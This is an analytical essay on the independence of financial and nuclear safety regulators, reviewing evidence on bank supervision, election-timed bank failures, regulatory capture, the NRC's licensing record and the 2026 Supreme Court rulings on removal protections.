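Later events made the German case look less reassuring. The payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed how the German authorities had checked the company's accounts and found a heightened risk of influence by the finance ministry, because BaFin reported to the ministry often and in detail, sometimes before taking action. The review did not cover bank supervision, and a heightened risk does not prove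 that the ministry influenced BaFin. But the IMF's failure to find interference in 2016 was weaker evidence than it seemed, since a ministry that hears of a decision in advance may be able to change it without leaving a record.

Even scoring the German law takes judgement. The federal president formally appoints and dismisses BaFin's board members, and the 2020 paper gives 0.75 for appointment by a head of state who does not also lead the government. But the president acts on the government's proposal or decision. Treating the government as the real decision-maker would give 0 for both appointment and removal, and lower Germany's total by half a point. At 0.4 percentage points of bad loans per index point, that is a difference of 0.2 percentage points, about as much as the effect of many real reforms.

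Australia's parliament can reject the standards that the bank supervisor sets. It had never done so by 2019, when the IMF gave a generally positive view of the supervisor's independence in practice. Parliament may have had no wish to interfere, but the supervisor may also have avoided proposing anything that parliament would reject.

Turkey's supervisor had strong legal independence, but the IMF noted in 2017 that its several channels of contact with the government, taken together, might allow political influence. Fraccaroli and colleagues list the 2015 appointment of the supervisor's head among recent examples of political interference in supervision.

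If errors like these were random, they would make independence look less useful than it is, because some countries with high scores would have dependent supervisors and some with low scores would have independent ones. But the errors may not be random, since a government that respects its supervisor probably also has honest courts and reliable accounts, which could reduce bad loans by themselves. The 2020 paper argues that changes in the law reflect actual independence better than the level of the score does. That may be true in many countries, but a government can pass a reform to satisfy the IMF and carry on as before.

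### Did independence cause the improvement?

Countries that make a supervisor more independent usually change other things at the same time. Britain's independence score rose in 2013 because of the length of one official's term, but Parliament replaced the whole agency that year, and international capital rules were getting stricter. South Korea set up a new supervisory commission in 1998, after a financial crisis, and in the following years a state company bought many of the banks' bad loans. Those purchases would have lowered the banks' bad-loan ratios whoever supervised them.

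Bad loans may also influence reform. A crisis can persuade politicians to give up control, and healthy banks can make giving it up seem harmless. Fraccaroli and colleagues point out that one bank's troubles are unlikely to cause a national reform, so their use of data on individual banks reduces this problem. But some of it remains, because bad loans at a country's banks tend to rise and fall together. A reform would look worse than it was if it passed in the middle of a crisis, and better if it passed just as a recovery began.

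Central bank independence is not associated with fewer bad loans, and this is some of the best evidence that supervisory independence itself matters. If good government explained both independent institutions and sound banks, countries with more independent central banks should also have fewer bad loans. The 2020 paper still finds a reduction of 2.5 points after adjusting for the arrival of joint European supervision in 2014, one of the largest other changes of the period.

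Bad loans may also have fallen because banks lent less. In the 2020 version, loan growth was lower by 0.177 in the year after a reform. The paper measures growth in logarithms, so this means banks had about 16% fewer loans than they would otherwise have had, not 0.18% fewer, as the paper states. The average bank's lending grew by less than 5% a year, so a drop of this size would turn growth into a sharp contraction. Exchange rates may explain some of the drop, because the paper measures loans in US dollars and a fall in a country's currency would look like a fall in lending.

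Making fewer new loans does not immediately lower a bank's bad-loan ratio. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, of which $5.80 are bad. If its total shrinks to $84 and the bad loans stay on its books, the ratio rises from 5.8% to 6.9%. Writing off old bad loans lowers the ratio much faster. If the bank instead writes off $2.90 of them, it has $2.90 of bad loans out of $97.10, or just under 3%. That would match the 2020 estimate almost exactly without any change in how carefully the bank lends. A supervisor may be right to insist on write-offs, because they make a bank admit its losses, but the improvement in the ratio is then mostly due to accounting.

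Over several years, less lending can reduce bad loans if banks turn away their riskiest customers. A commentary in Addis Fortune (2020) suggests that the lost loans may have been poor ones anyway. Some probably were, but an overly strict supervisor would also make banks refuse sound borrowers, and the bad-loan ratio does not distinguish the two. The banks do not seem to have suffered. After a reform, their cost-to-income ratio fell by 1.2 percentage points and their interest margin did not change significantly. Any harm from excessive caution would fall mainly on the people and firms that could not borrow. Bank Underground lists the effect on lending among the questions that still need research.

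## Do politics change individual supervisory decisions?

National averages cannot show whether a supervisor went easy on a particular bank. Researchers can test this in the United States because state and federal supervisors take turns overseeing many of the same banks, and because states elect their governors on fixed dates, not all in the same year.

### Two examiners at one bank

Most American commercial banks have a state charter rather than a federal one. From 1996 to 2010 these banks made up about 80% of commercial banks and held 38% of the assets. Each has a state supervisor, the state's banking department, and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. To spare banks two examinations in the same year, a 1994 law let the two supervisors alternate examinations, which take place every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 for smaller ones.

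*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses these turns to compare the supervisors. Banks' choice of supervisor would normally distort such a comparison, but under the rotation the supervisors alternate on a set schedule, whatever the bank's condition.

Each examination ends with an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It is called a CAMELS rating, after the six things that examiners grade: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A 1 or 2 means few concerns. A worse rating can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance and make it harder to get approval for a merger. Agarwal and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

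R(i,t) = b(i) + q(t) + β·F(i,t) + e(i,t)

R is the rating that bank i received in quarter t. b(i) is the bank's usual rating, and q(t) is the effect of anything that affected all banks in that quarter, such as a recession. F is 1 if a federal supervisor led the examination and 0 if a state supervisor did, and e is the remaining variation. β is therefore the difference between the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same bank.

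Across 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks, federal ratings were about a tenth of a point worse on a five-point scale (β = 0.095). Most examinations leave the rating unchanged, and the gap is about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time. It was widest for management (0.119), the grade that depends most on the examiner's judgement.

| Change in overall rating | By federal supervisors | By state supervisors |
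| --- | --- | --- |
| All downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

Agarwal and colleagues say that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Their table gives a ratio of 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for the more serious ones. The Federal Reserve was stricter than the FDIC, making 2.7 downgrades for every one made by the state supervisors it alternated with.

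State supervisors also partly reversed federal downgrades. The average rating worsened by about 0.07 after a first federal examination, then improved by about 0.05 after the state examination that followed. This counts against the more favourable explanation that the rotation saves money by alternating quick state examinations with thorough federal ones. A less thorough examiner might miss problems, but would have no reason to reverse a thorough examiner's findings.

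The gap does not show how strict either supervisor would be alone. Federal examiners who expect the state to be lenient next time may downgrade a bank early to compensate. The study also covers mainly small, healthy banks. A bank leaves the rotation if its rating falls to 3 or worse, and in 1996 average assets were $160 million for banks whose examinations alternated between the state and the Federal Reserve, and $95 million for those that alternated between the state and the FDIC.

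Banks behaved differently under the two supervisors. After a federal examination, they reported slightly more capital, lower profits and more bad loans. The share of loans reported as bad rose by only 0.04 percentage points, from an average of 1.2%, but this confirms that strict examination can raise reported bad loans. Some of the changes began up to six months before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for a tougher visit.

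### Did leniency cost anything?

Agarwal and colleagues checked whether banks fared worse in states where the gap between federal and state ratings was wider. Softer ratings would do no harm if state examiners graded more generously but still required banks to fix the same problems. The gap was about 40% wider in states with a bank failure rate one standard deviation above the average. It was also wider where the FDIC had to sell troubled banks' assets at a deeper discount and, less clearly, where banks had repaid less of their bailout money from the 2008 crisis.

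These links may not be causal, because a local slump could produce both failing banks and lenient examiners. The link with failures also disappeared when Agarwal and colleagues included all their measures of bank trouble in one equation. The strongest remaining link was with the share of "problem banks", but that share depends partly on the examiners' own judgements, because a problem bank is one they rate 4 or 5.

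The same difficulty affects their test on individual banks. If a bank's past federal ratings exceeded its state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual, it was 40% more likely to become a problem bank later. This held after adjusting for the bank's past ratings and for how often the supervisors had disagreed in either direction. This suggests federal examiners saw real trouble earlier, though part of the effect may come from strict examiners continuing to rate strictly.

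Agarwal and colleagues also used the start of the rotation as a separate test. Before it, state-chartered banks had federal and state oversight at every examination. Afterwards, a federal supervisor led only about every other one. The study compared these banks with similar national banks and savings institutions whose supervision had not changed. In the two years after rotation began, the state banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to the others, and their reported bad loans fell by 0.15 percentage points. Nothing suggests that the banks suddenly became safer, so more lenient supervision is the likelier explanation.

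When two supervisors take turns, the more lenient one can weaken the effect of the stricter one's work. This complicates Fraccaroli's finding in favour of shared supervision in corrupt countries.

### Why were the states softer?

The local economy had one of the largest effects. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap was more than 50% wider, and weak house prices widened it by a further 20% or so. Closing a bank does the most local damage at such times, but its loans are also most likely to go bad then. State supervisors apparently did not need a promotion mandate to give weight to local jobs and credit. The study cannot show whether they did this on their own initiative or because a governor or legislator pressed them.

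Skill probably mattered too. The gap was narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training and in states that had more examiners with over five years' experience, although the statistical evidence for both is weak. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the budget relative to the assets under supervision made a measurable difference.

State bank examiners were stricter in states where more of them later took jobs in finance. Agarwal and colleagues estimated each state's share of such moves from CVs on a networking website, and found that the gap between state and federal ratings was about 25% narrower for each standard deviation increase in that share. They infer that banks hire the ablest examiners. The share may reflect both ability and temptation, so the result does not rule out that some examiners were tempted to go easy on banks they hoped to work for, but it does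 suggest that this hope was not the main reason for leniency.

Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation. Neither the number of officials convicted of corruption in a state nor a ranking of its integrity laws was linked to leniency. One of their proxies, state and local government spending per person, was linked to a wider gap, and this link was about as strong as the one with unemployment. Public spending is a poor measure of whether banks have captured their supervisor, so they were right not to make much of this result. But another version of *Inconsistent Regulators* attributed some of the differences between states to industry capture. The evidence against capture is therefore less firm than the evidence that local conditions matter.

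The study's most direct test of political dependence compares state supervisors by who controlled their budget. Supervisors were more lenient where the legislature controlled it, and stricter where a statute or a banking board did. These differences faded when Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for other features of the states, so the test is inconclusive.

### Failures before elections

If politicians delay bank closures for electoral reasons, fewer banks should fail just before an election and more just after. Brown and Dinç tested this in *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005) on 164 of the largest banks in 21 emerging markets from 1994 to 2000. In the year before an election, a bank was about 70% less likely to fail. Only 40 of the banks failed, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. In later work they found that governments are also less likely to act against a failing bank when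 the rest of the banking system is weak.

Liu and Ngo (2014), in *Elections, political competition and bank failure*, looked for the same pattern in the United States. The law sets the dates of governor elections long in advance, so a bank's troubles cannot affect them. Because the dates differ between states, researchers can compare banks in states about to vote with banks in other states in the same year. The table shows the number of failures around these elections from 1934 to 2012. It includes both commercial banks and savings institutions, and rescues with FDIC money are counted as failures.

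| | Year before election | Year after election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis years (1986–92 and 2007–10) | 705 | 577 |
| Other years | 236 | 386 |
| Other years: bank closed | 154 | 339 |
| Other years: bank kept open with FDIC help | 82 | 47 |

Outside crises, bank failures were almost 40% less common before elections than after them. Closures fell by more than half, while rescues that kept the bank open became more common. Some politicians may therefore have arranged help for banks instead of delaying action. In crises the pattern reversed. Liu and Ngo argue that failures are harder to postpone in a crisis and that politicians can blame them on national events, but crises may also have peaked in election years.

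Liu and Ngo estimated each bank's risk of failure from 1976 to 2010, adjusting for its finances, the state's economy and the year. For state-chartered banks, the estimated risk was 43% lower in the year before an election (the coefficient was −0.56, which multiplies the risk by e^(−0.56), or 0.57). Liu and Ngo round this reduction to 45%. Other statistical methods gave reductions from about 20% to 65%.

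The result is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large up to one time in ten. Liu and Ngo also ran the test on federally chartered banks, which should have shown no effect because a governor's appointees do not supervise them. The estimated reduction for those banks was about 40%, nearly the same as for state banks, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Something other than the governor's influence over the state supervisor may therefore explain part of the pattern.

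Their findings on political control are stronger evidence of interference. The whole reduction in failures came from states where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the legislature, and there it was about twice the average. These states had more failures at other times, as one would expect if politicians were postponing them. A governor who faces a hostile legislature has less freedom to help a bank and more opponents watching for favours. This fits Carrigan and Poole's point that divided government can protect an agency even when the law does not.

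In 1991, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress tried to limit delays by requiring supervisors to take over a bank whose capital fell below 2% of its assets. Liu and Ngo found that the drop in failures before elections was about as large after the law as before. AmTrust, a savings institution in Cleveland, shows how politicians could get around the rule. When the FDIC tried to seize it in January 2009, a local congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the seizure. The FDIC closed AmTrust that December, 11 months before Ohio next elected a governor, so that election is unlikely to have been the reason for the delay.

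Russia shows a similar pattern, but the evidence for a political explanation is weaker. Fungáčová, Karas and colleagues (2022), in *The politics of bank failures in Russia*, studied more than 700 failures around four presidential elections and found fewer in the 12 months before a vote. But the drop was no larger among the banks whose failure would have hurt politicians most. All Russian banks also face the same election dates, and the study covers only four elections, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of other national events.

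### Appointees, lobbyists and well-connected directors

Unlike the election studies, *Political Incentives for Regulatory Forbearance*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, compares supervisors who are more dependent on politicians with those who are less so. It looks at the return investors demand for funding banks. If investors doubt that a supervisor will expose a bank's problems, they should demand a higher return for the added risk.

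State-chartered banks paid more for debt and equity where a political appointee chaired the state supervisor. They paid more than federally chartered banks in the same state, which rules out the state's economy as a simple explanation, and more than state-chartered banks in states whose supervisor was independent of elected officials. The difference grew as an election for governor approached, and banks under political appointees were especially likely to fail just after the election.

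This is the closest match between a specific form of political dependence and a change in outcomes. A fixed difference between states, such as a more old-fashioned banking industry, would not explain an effect that grows and shrinks with the electoral calendar. But funding costs reflect what investors believe about a supervisor, and investors could be wrong about how lenient it is.

Banks also try to influence supervisors directly. Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that American supervisors were 44.7% less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied. These banks took more risk and performed worse than other banks, which suggests that better management does not explain the difference.

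Lobbying may still have an innocent effect, which is to give supervisors information about a bank and so let them concentrate costly investigations on banks they know less about. The Cato Institute's brief on the paper concludes that capture fits the evidence better, but that this explanation is hard to rule out entirely. Lambert used instrumental variables to separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of other differences between banks that lobby and banks that don't. This method carries the usual risk that the instrument affects enforcement in some way other than through lobbying.

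Personal ties may have a similar effect without any lobbying. *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2016) examined the boards of 448 listed American banking groups from 2001 to 2013. At 157 of them, at least one director had worked for a regulator or advised one, for example on the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank. When a bank takes more risk, its supervisor should make it hold more capital. Banks with such directors raised their capital by less than other banks did for the same increase in risk, which left taxpayers exposed to more of the possible loss.

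Lim and colleagues found that connections to the Federal Reserve were associated with weaker discipline only at banks that the Federal Reserve itself supervised. This suggests that the weaker discipline was not explained by directors knowing how to satisfy the rules with less capital. American banks face broadly the same rules whichever federal agency supervises them, so knowledge gained from the Federal Reserve should also have helped banks under the FDIC.

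Lim and colleagues also found no sign that the effect was larger in more corrupt states, as it might be if officials were trading favours for jobs. They suggest that supervisors are unconsciously kinder to institutions whose directors they know or know of. Protecting a supervisor from politicians would do nothing about this kind of influence. Their findings do not contradict the rotation study's finding on examiners' careers, because 86% of the connections came from advisory posts and only 14% from previous employment at a regulator. They also studied large listed groups, while most banks in the rotation study were small.

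### Moving decisions away from local politicians

German savings banks show how decisions about rescuing a bank can turn out differently at the local and state levels. Municipalities have a large say in these banks, and local politicians often sit on their supervisory boards. When a savings bank gets into trouble, local politicians can rescue it with taxpayers' money, or the state's savings bank association can rescue it with money from a shared safety net.

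Banks got into trouble about equally often at every point in the electoral cycle, but local politicians were 30% less likely to rescue one in the year before an election, presumably because voters dislike their taxes going to a bank. Outside crises, rescues in the United States became more common before elections, but a national insurance fund paid for them, not local taxpayers. Politicians in both countries seem to have avoided whatever would upset local voters, which was a bank closure in the United States and a bailout in the other country.

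The banks that local politicians rescued went through less restructuring and then performed worse than those the association rescued. They made more loans on preferential terms, and incomes and employment in their areas grew more slowly. Local politicians might have chosen to rescue the worst banks, so the comparison uses election dates as an instrument, because they affect who carries out the rescue but should not affect the bank's financial condition. That assumption is somewhat doubtful, because other research finds that state-owned banks lend more before elections, which could affect their later losses. The evidence also concerns politicians as owners and rescuers of banks, and supervisors may behave differently.

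In November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the largest euro-area banks from national supervisors. Haselmann, Singla and Vig compared banks that had lent to the same firm, so that differences between borrowers could not explain the result. They found that banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against the same borrower than banks that stayed under their national supervisor. They also found that national supervisors had treated larger banks more leniently, and that the ECB removed this advantage.

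Moving supervision further from the banks also had drawbacks. The banks' own estimates of risk became less informative under the ECB, which suggests that a central supervisor understood local borrowers less well. Some risky lending also moved to smaller banks that the ECB did not supervise directly. In 2013, Agarwal and colleagues had already expected national supervisors to know their banks better but to protect them in hard times, and had recommended triggers that would let a more distant supervisor step in.

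### Was the stricter supervisor right?

Unlike country comparisons, the rotation study shows that the same bank, under the same rules, gets a different rating depending on who examines it. A country's courts, culture or accounting standards cannot explain that difference. But the study has no independent measure of what the rating should have been. Agarwal and colleagues accept that an economy with no problem banks might be taking too little risk, and that this makes it hard to say whether the states' leniency was good or bad.

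Some evidence favours stricter supervision. Banks' lending grew at about the same rate after federal examinations as after state ones, so the tougher ratings did not noticeably reduce credit, at least in the short run. Shareholders may benefit from supervision as well. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2017) studied banks that the Federal Reserve unexpectedly began to watch less closely. The market value of their equity fell by 7% relative to its book value, they manipulated reported earnings more, and they seem to have spent more on internal audits to make up for the lost oversight.

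The European evidence is less reassuring. Haselmann, Singla and Vig found that firms that borrowed mainly from banks under the ECB's tighter supervision had lower sales, employment and investment. Some of those firms may have been too risky to lend to, but others were probably sound.

The election studies have a similar gap, because they count failures that politicians may have postponed but don't measure what the delays cost. AmTrust gives an idea of how much a delay could cost. Its equity fell by $667 million in the year before the FDIC closed it, and the failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion. Some of that money was already lost when the FDIC first tried to act, and another bank given the same 11 months might have recovered.

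## What does independence cost, and can a law secure it?

If politicians sometimes delay action against failing banks, an obvious remedy is to give the decision to officials they cannot overrule. This has drawbacks, and it has also become much harder to write into law in the United States, because the Supreme Court struck down the main legal protection for the heads of independent agencies in June 2026.

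### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Safety regulators make choices that engineering cannot settle. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby already face. No calculation shows that 0.1% is a better goal than 1% or 0.01%. A stricter goal makes electricity more expensive and a looser one puts more neighbours at risk, and the commissioners who chose between them did not answer to voters.

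Chief Justice John Roberts made the democratic case against independence in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). When officials use power badly, he argued, voters should know whom to blame and "whom to fire". A president who cannot dismiss a commissioner can tell voters that someone else is to blame for a bad decision. Roberts also denied that independence takes an agency out of politics. If the president cannot direct it, he wrote, Congress tends to gain influence over it instead. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan in support, though Kagan, now a justice, joined the dissent. The savings and loan crisis gives some support to his claim about Congress, since the politicians who met the examiners of Lincoln Savings were senators.

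The best-known reply comes from Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argues that legislators should insulate an agency from political control only if they can state its goal clearly enough to check whether the agency meets it, the public's wishes on the subject are fairly stable, and politicians would struggle to keep to the goal themselves. The agency's tools must also be likely to work, and it must not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

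A central bank with an inflation target comes close to passing this test. The NRC does less well, because Congress told it to provide "adequate protection" to the public and mostly left it to decide what that means. Congress could fix this without giving up the NRC's independence by voting on the 0.1% goal itself and leaving the NRC to judge whether a particular plant meets it. Elected politicians would then settle the question of values and stay out of individual cases, where their interference is hardest to detect. This works only if someone can estimate the risk well enough to set a goal, which is difficult for a new technology.

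### Capture without politicians

Independence may also remove a check on the industry's influence over its regulator. Firms deal with their regulator every day and usually know more about their plants than it does. Elected politicians are among the few people who can make a captured regulator change course.

The NRC's handling of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio supports this worry. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the reactor's pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. The NRC's chairman rejected that finding, but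 if it is right, an independent commission with no promotion mandate was clearly lenient toward a company it regulated.

Political control helps against capture only when politicians are less sympathetic to the industry than the regulator is, and often they are not. Congress pressed the Federal Aviation Administration to delegate more work to manufacturers and pushed for more offshore drilling. At Davis-Besse, the criticism came from an inspector general, who investigates the agency but does not run it. A legislature can therefore guard against capture by adding people who check the regulator's work, without letting ministers decide its cases.

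### Blamed for accidents, never for delay

Officials who approve a reactor that later melts down can expect hearings and the end of their careers, but they face no such penalty for taking two extra years to approve a safe one. During the delay, coal plants may run in the reactor's place, and their smoke kills people, but nobody can name the victims or trace their deaths to the NRC. A regulator that responds to blame will therefore be too cautious, and freeing it from politicians shields it from the people most likely to complain about the delay.

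President Trump made this charge in a May 2025 executive order on the NRC. He accused the agency of guarding against the most remote risks without proper regard for the cost. He noted that it bills applicants by the hour, so longer reviews bring in more fees, and that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

Those two are the third and fourth reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC took nearly four years to license them, finishing in 2012. They started up about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, against an early estimate of about $14 billion. The NRC licensed 14 large reactors from 2012 to 2018. Utilities started building only four and abandoned two of those, in South Carolina, after spending about $9 billion. They did not build the other ten, mainly because natural gas had become cheap and demand for electricity had stopped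 growing.

Earlier decades are harder to judge. Utilities cancelled dozens of reactors in the 1970s, many of them before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as interest rates rose and demand grew more slowly than expected. After the accident the NRC added many requirements, and builders had to redesign half-finished plants. This raised costs, but nobody can say with much confidence how many reactors it stopped. New reactors in Finland and France, under other regulators, also finished more than ten years late, which suggests that inexperienced builders and unfinished designs cause much of the delay.

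Still, licensing is expensive and can be slow. NuScale, which designs small reactors, put the cost of its application at about $500 million, and the NRC took about six years to certify the design, from the end of 2016 to January 2023. Even with certification, NuScale's first project ended ten months later, after the expected price of its electricity rose by about half.

The objection that a safety-only agency will be too cautious is therefore partly right. The NRC was slow and costly, though it was probably not the main reason Americans built so few reactors after 2000. While it was slow with new plants, it could also be too lenient with a running one, as Davis-Besse shows. A published deadline is one remedy for slowness that does not require a duty to promote the industry. It makes delay visible and gives the agency a reason to avoid it.

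### New aims and a dismissed commissioner

Congress tried a mild version of this remedy in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The Act required the NRC to cut licensing fees, expand its capacity to review advanced reactors and speed up approvals at existing power plant sites, according to C3 News Mag, a magazine that supports nuclear power. The NRC also had to rewrite its mission statement to say it would regulate efficiently and not unnecessarily limit the use or benefits of nuclear energy. In January 2025 it adopted a statement describing its work as "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

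This duty is weaker than the Atomic Energy Commission's old duty to promote nuclear power, because an agency can avoid needless obstruction without trying to make an industry grow. It resembles the duty of Britain's former bank supervisor to "have regard" to competitiveness. The executive order of May 2025 went further by setting an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and telling the NRC to overhaul its regulations. *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* (Goldberg, 2026) describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. If that is right, the agency acquired something close to a promotion mandate through presidential control, without a vote in Congress.

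Three weeks later the President dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran to 2029. He was the first commissioner a president had fired since the NRC began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The dismissal email gave no reason. Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reported a White House spokeswoman as saying that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". The American Nuclear Society (2025), which represents the profession and wants more reactors, objected that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and could delay new reactors. Investors in a plant that will run for 60 years have reason to want a regulator that does not change with each president.

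Reviews have since become faster. In March 2026 the NRC approved construction of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming five months ahead of its original schedule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. The safety review was 11% under budget, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower's Natrium Advanced Reactor*. In September the NRC approved a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after 14 months.

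The order may have helped, since the NRC shortened TerraPower's timetable two months after the President signed the order. But the NRC had accepted TerraPower's application in May 2024, before the ADVANCE Act became law, and the company had been preparing it with the agency's staff since 2022. An NRC official gives another explanation, that artificial intelligence is cutting months off reviews (Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

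The NRC has done this with fewer people. Its staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which defends the changes and takes its figures from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Most of the people GAO asked were not worried about safety or the speed of reviews, and nine in ten departures were resignations or retirements. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

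None of this shows yet whether reactors will be less safe. The plants approved in 2026 will not run for years, and any fault a reviewer missed may not appear until long after that.

### What protects a regulator from dismissal and orders

American law has relied on several devices to limit politicians' control over regulators. The NRC, for example, has five commissioners with five-year terms, one of which ends each June. If nobody leaves early, a president who takes office in January cannot appoint a majority until the middle of the third year. A president who could dismiss commissioners at will could start replacing them immediately. Staggered terms and the other devices therefore depend heavily on the rule that a president may remove a member only for a cause such as neglect of duty.

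| Device | How it protects the agency | Position in the United States in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Members outlast the president who chose them | Still in law, but a president can usually cut a term short |
| Removal only for cause | A member can refuse an order and keep the job | Upheld for the Federal Reserve, struck down for the Federal Trade Commission and doubtful at similar agencies |
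| Board with members of both parties | The minority can object in public | A president can dismiss the minority and leave its seats empty |
| Power to issue rules without approval | Nobody outside can quietly block a draft | Important rules go to the White House for review |
| Power to publish findings without approval | A supervisor can tell the public what it found | Depends on each agency's law; staff may not contradict the President's view of the law |

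The last two rows reflect an order that the President signed on 18 February 2025. *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025) requires independent agencies to send significant rules to a White House office before publishing them. It lets the Office of Management and Budget set performance standards for the agencies' heads and, so far as the law allows, stop the agencies spending money on particular activities. It also binds their staff to the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General. The NRC now complies, and its October 2026 rule on reactor designs that other departments have already authorised has a heading for White House review under the order.

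The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates but covers its supervision and regulation of banks, where there is better evidence that independence reduces bad loans. On the index that Fraccaroli and colleagues used, a supervisor scores lower if its rules need outside approval. Review is not quite the same as approval, but it gives the White House a similar chance to hold up a draft.

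The order does not mention individual examinations. A president who can dismiss an agency's leaders hardly needs it to.

### What the Supreme Court left standing

*Trump v. Slaughter* began in March 2025, when the president dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss at will the officials who use it. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners for 91 years.

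The Court treated the Federal Trade Commission as executive because the agency writes binding rules, decides cases against firms and sues them. Any safety regulator that can correct a firm's faults will probably have at least one of these powers. The ruling concerned one agency, but the Court had already let the President remove members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission while their cases continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The statute that promised Hanson a fixed term had not protected him either, and he had been out of office for a year when the Court ruled.

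The Court did leave some room, noting that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may count as help to Congress rather than executive power, and that Congress may set up independent bodies to assist it. A body that only investigates firms and publishes what it finds might therefore keep its legal protection from the president. If so, Congress can give a regulator that protection or the power to correct firms, but perhaps not both.

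The Federal Reserve is the one clear exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, the Court upheld the rule that the president may remove Fed governors only for cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that a governor must first receive notice and a chance to answer the charges, and that courts can review the president's reasons. The Court did not decide whether the president had good cause to remove Lisa Cook, whom he accused of mortgage fraud.

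The majority justified the exception on the ground that the first national banks influenced the currency free of presidential control. That history supports an exception for monetary policy much better than one for bank supervision. In the *Slaughter* dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), it is uncertain whether the exception covers the Federal Reserve's work outside monetary policy.

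For now, the governors' protection from dismissal covers both monetary policy and supervision in practice, because the same seven people do both. The post of vice chair for supervision is less secure. Michael Barr resigned from it in February 2025 but stayed on as a governor, saying he wanted to avoid a distracting dispute over the post. Ioannidou found that combining supervision with monetary policy can distort supervision, but in the United States combining them may now be the only way to give a bank supervisor strong protection from dismissal.

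### Protections that do not rest on removal law

Congress can still set rules for how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or a majority large enough that it must include someone from the minority party. A president who emptied the minority party's seats would then stop the agency from acting.

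Whether that makes anyone safer depends on what happens when the agency is paralysed. Nobody may build a reactor without a licence, so a paralysed NRC would block new reactors, which is the cautious outcome. But existing plants would keep running, because the NRC could not order them to stop. In an industry where firms may launch products without permission, a paralysed regulator would leave them unsupervised.

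Duties written into a statute are harder to remove than those an agency has chosen for itself. A 1957 law set up an expert committee on reactor safety under the Atomic Energy Commission, and it now advises the NRC. The executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to cut the committee to the legal minimum, and in November 2026 the NRC published a rule to do so. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would lose its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and its right to a reply within 90 days when it recommends a new rule. It would keep the reviews that the NRC believes the statute requires. A legislature that wants a regulator to publish its findings should therefore write both the duty and a deadline into the law.

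Public comment has also had some effect. The November rule on licensing hearings sets strict completion dates, but the NRC dropped two of its proposals, one of which would have limited representation by non-lawyers (National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026)).

A firm that loses its licence can sue, and a court can make the agency explain its decision. But since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, courts have usually refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Courts are therefore a weak check on forbearance, the failure that critics of political control fear most.

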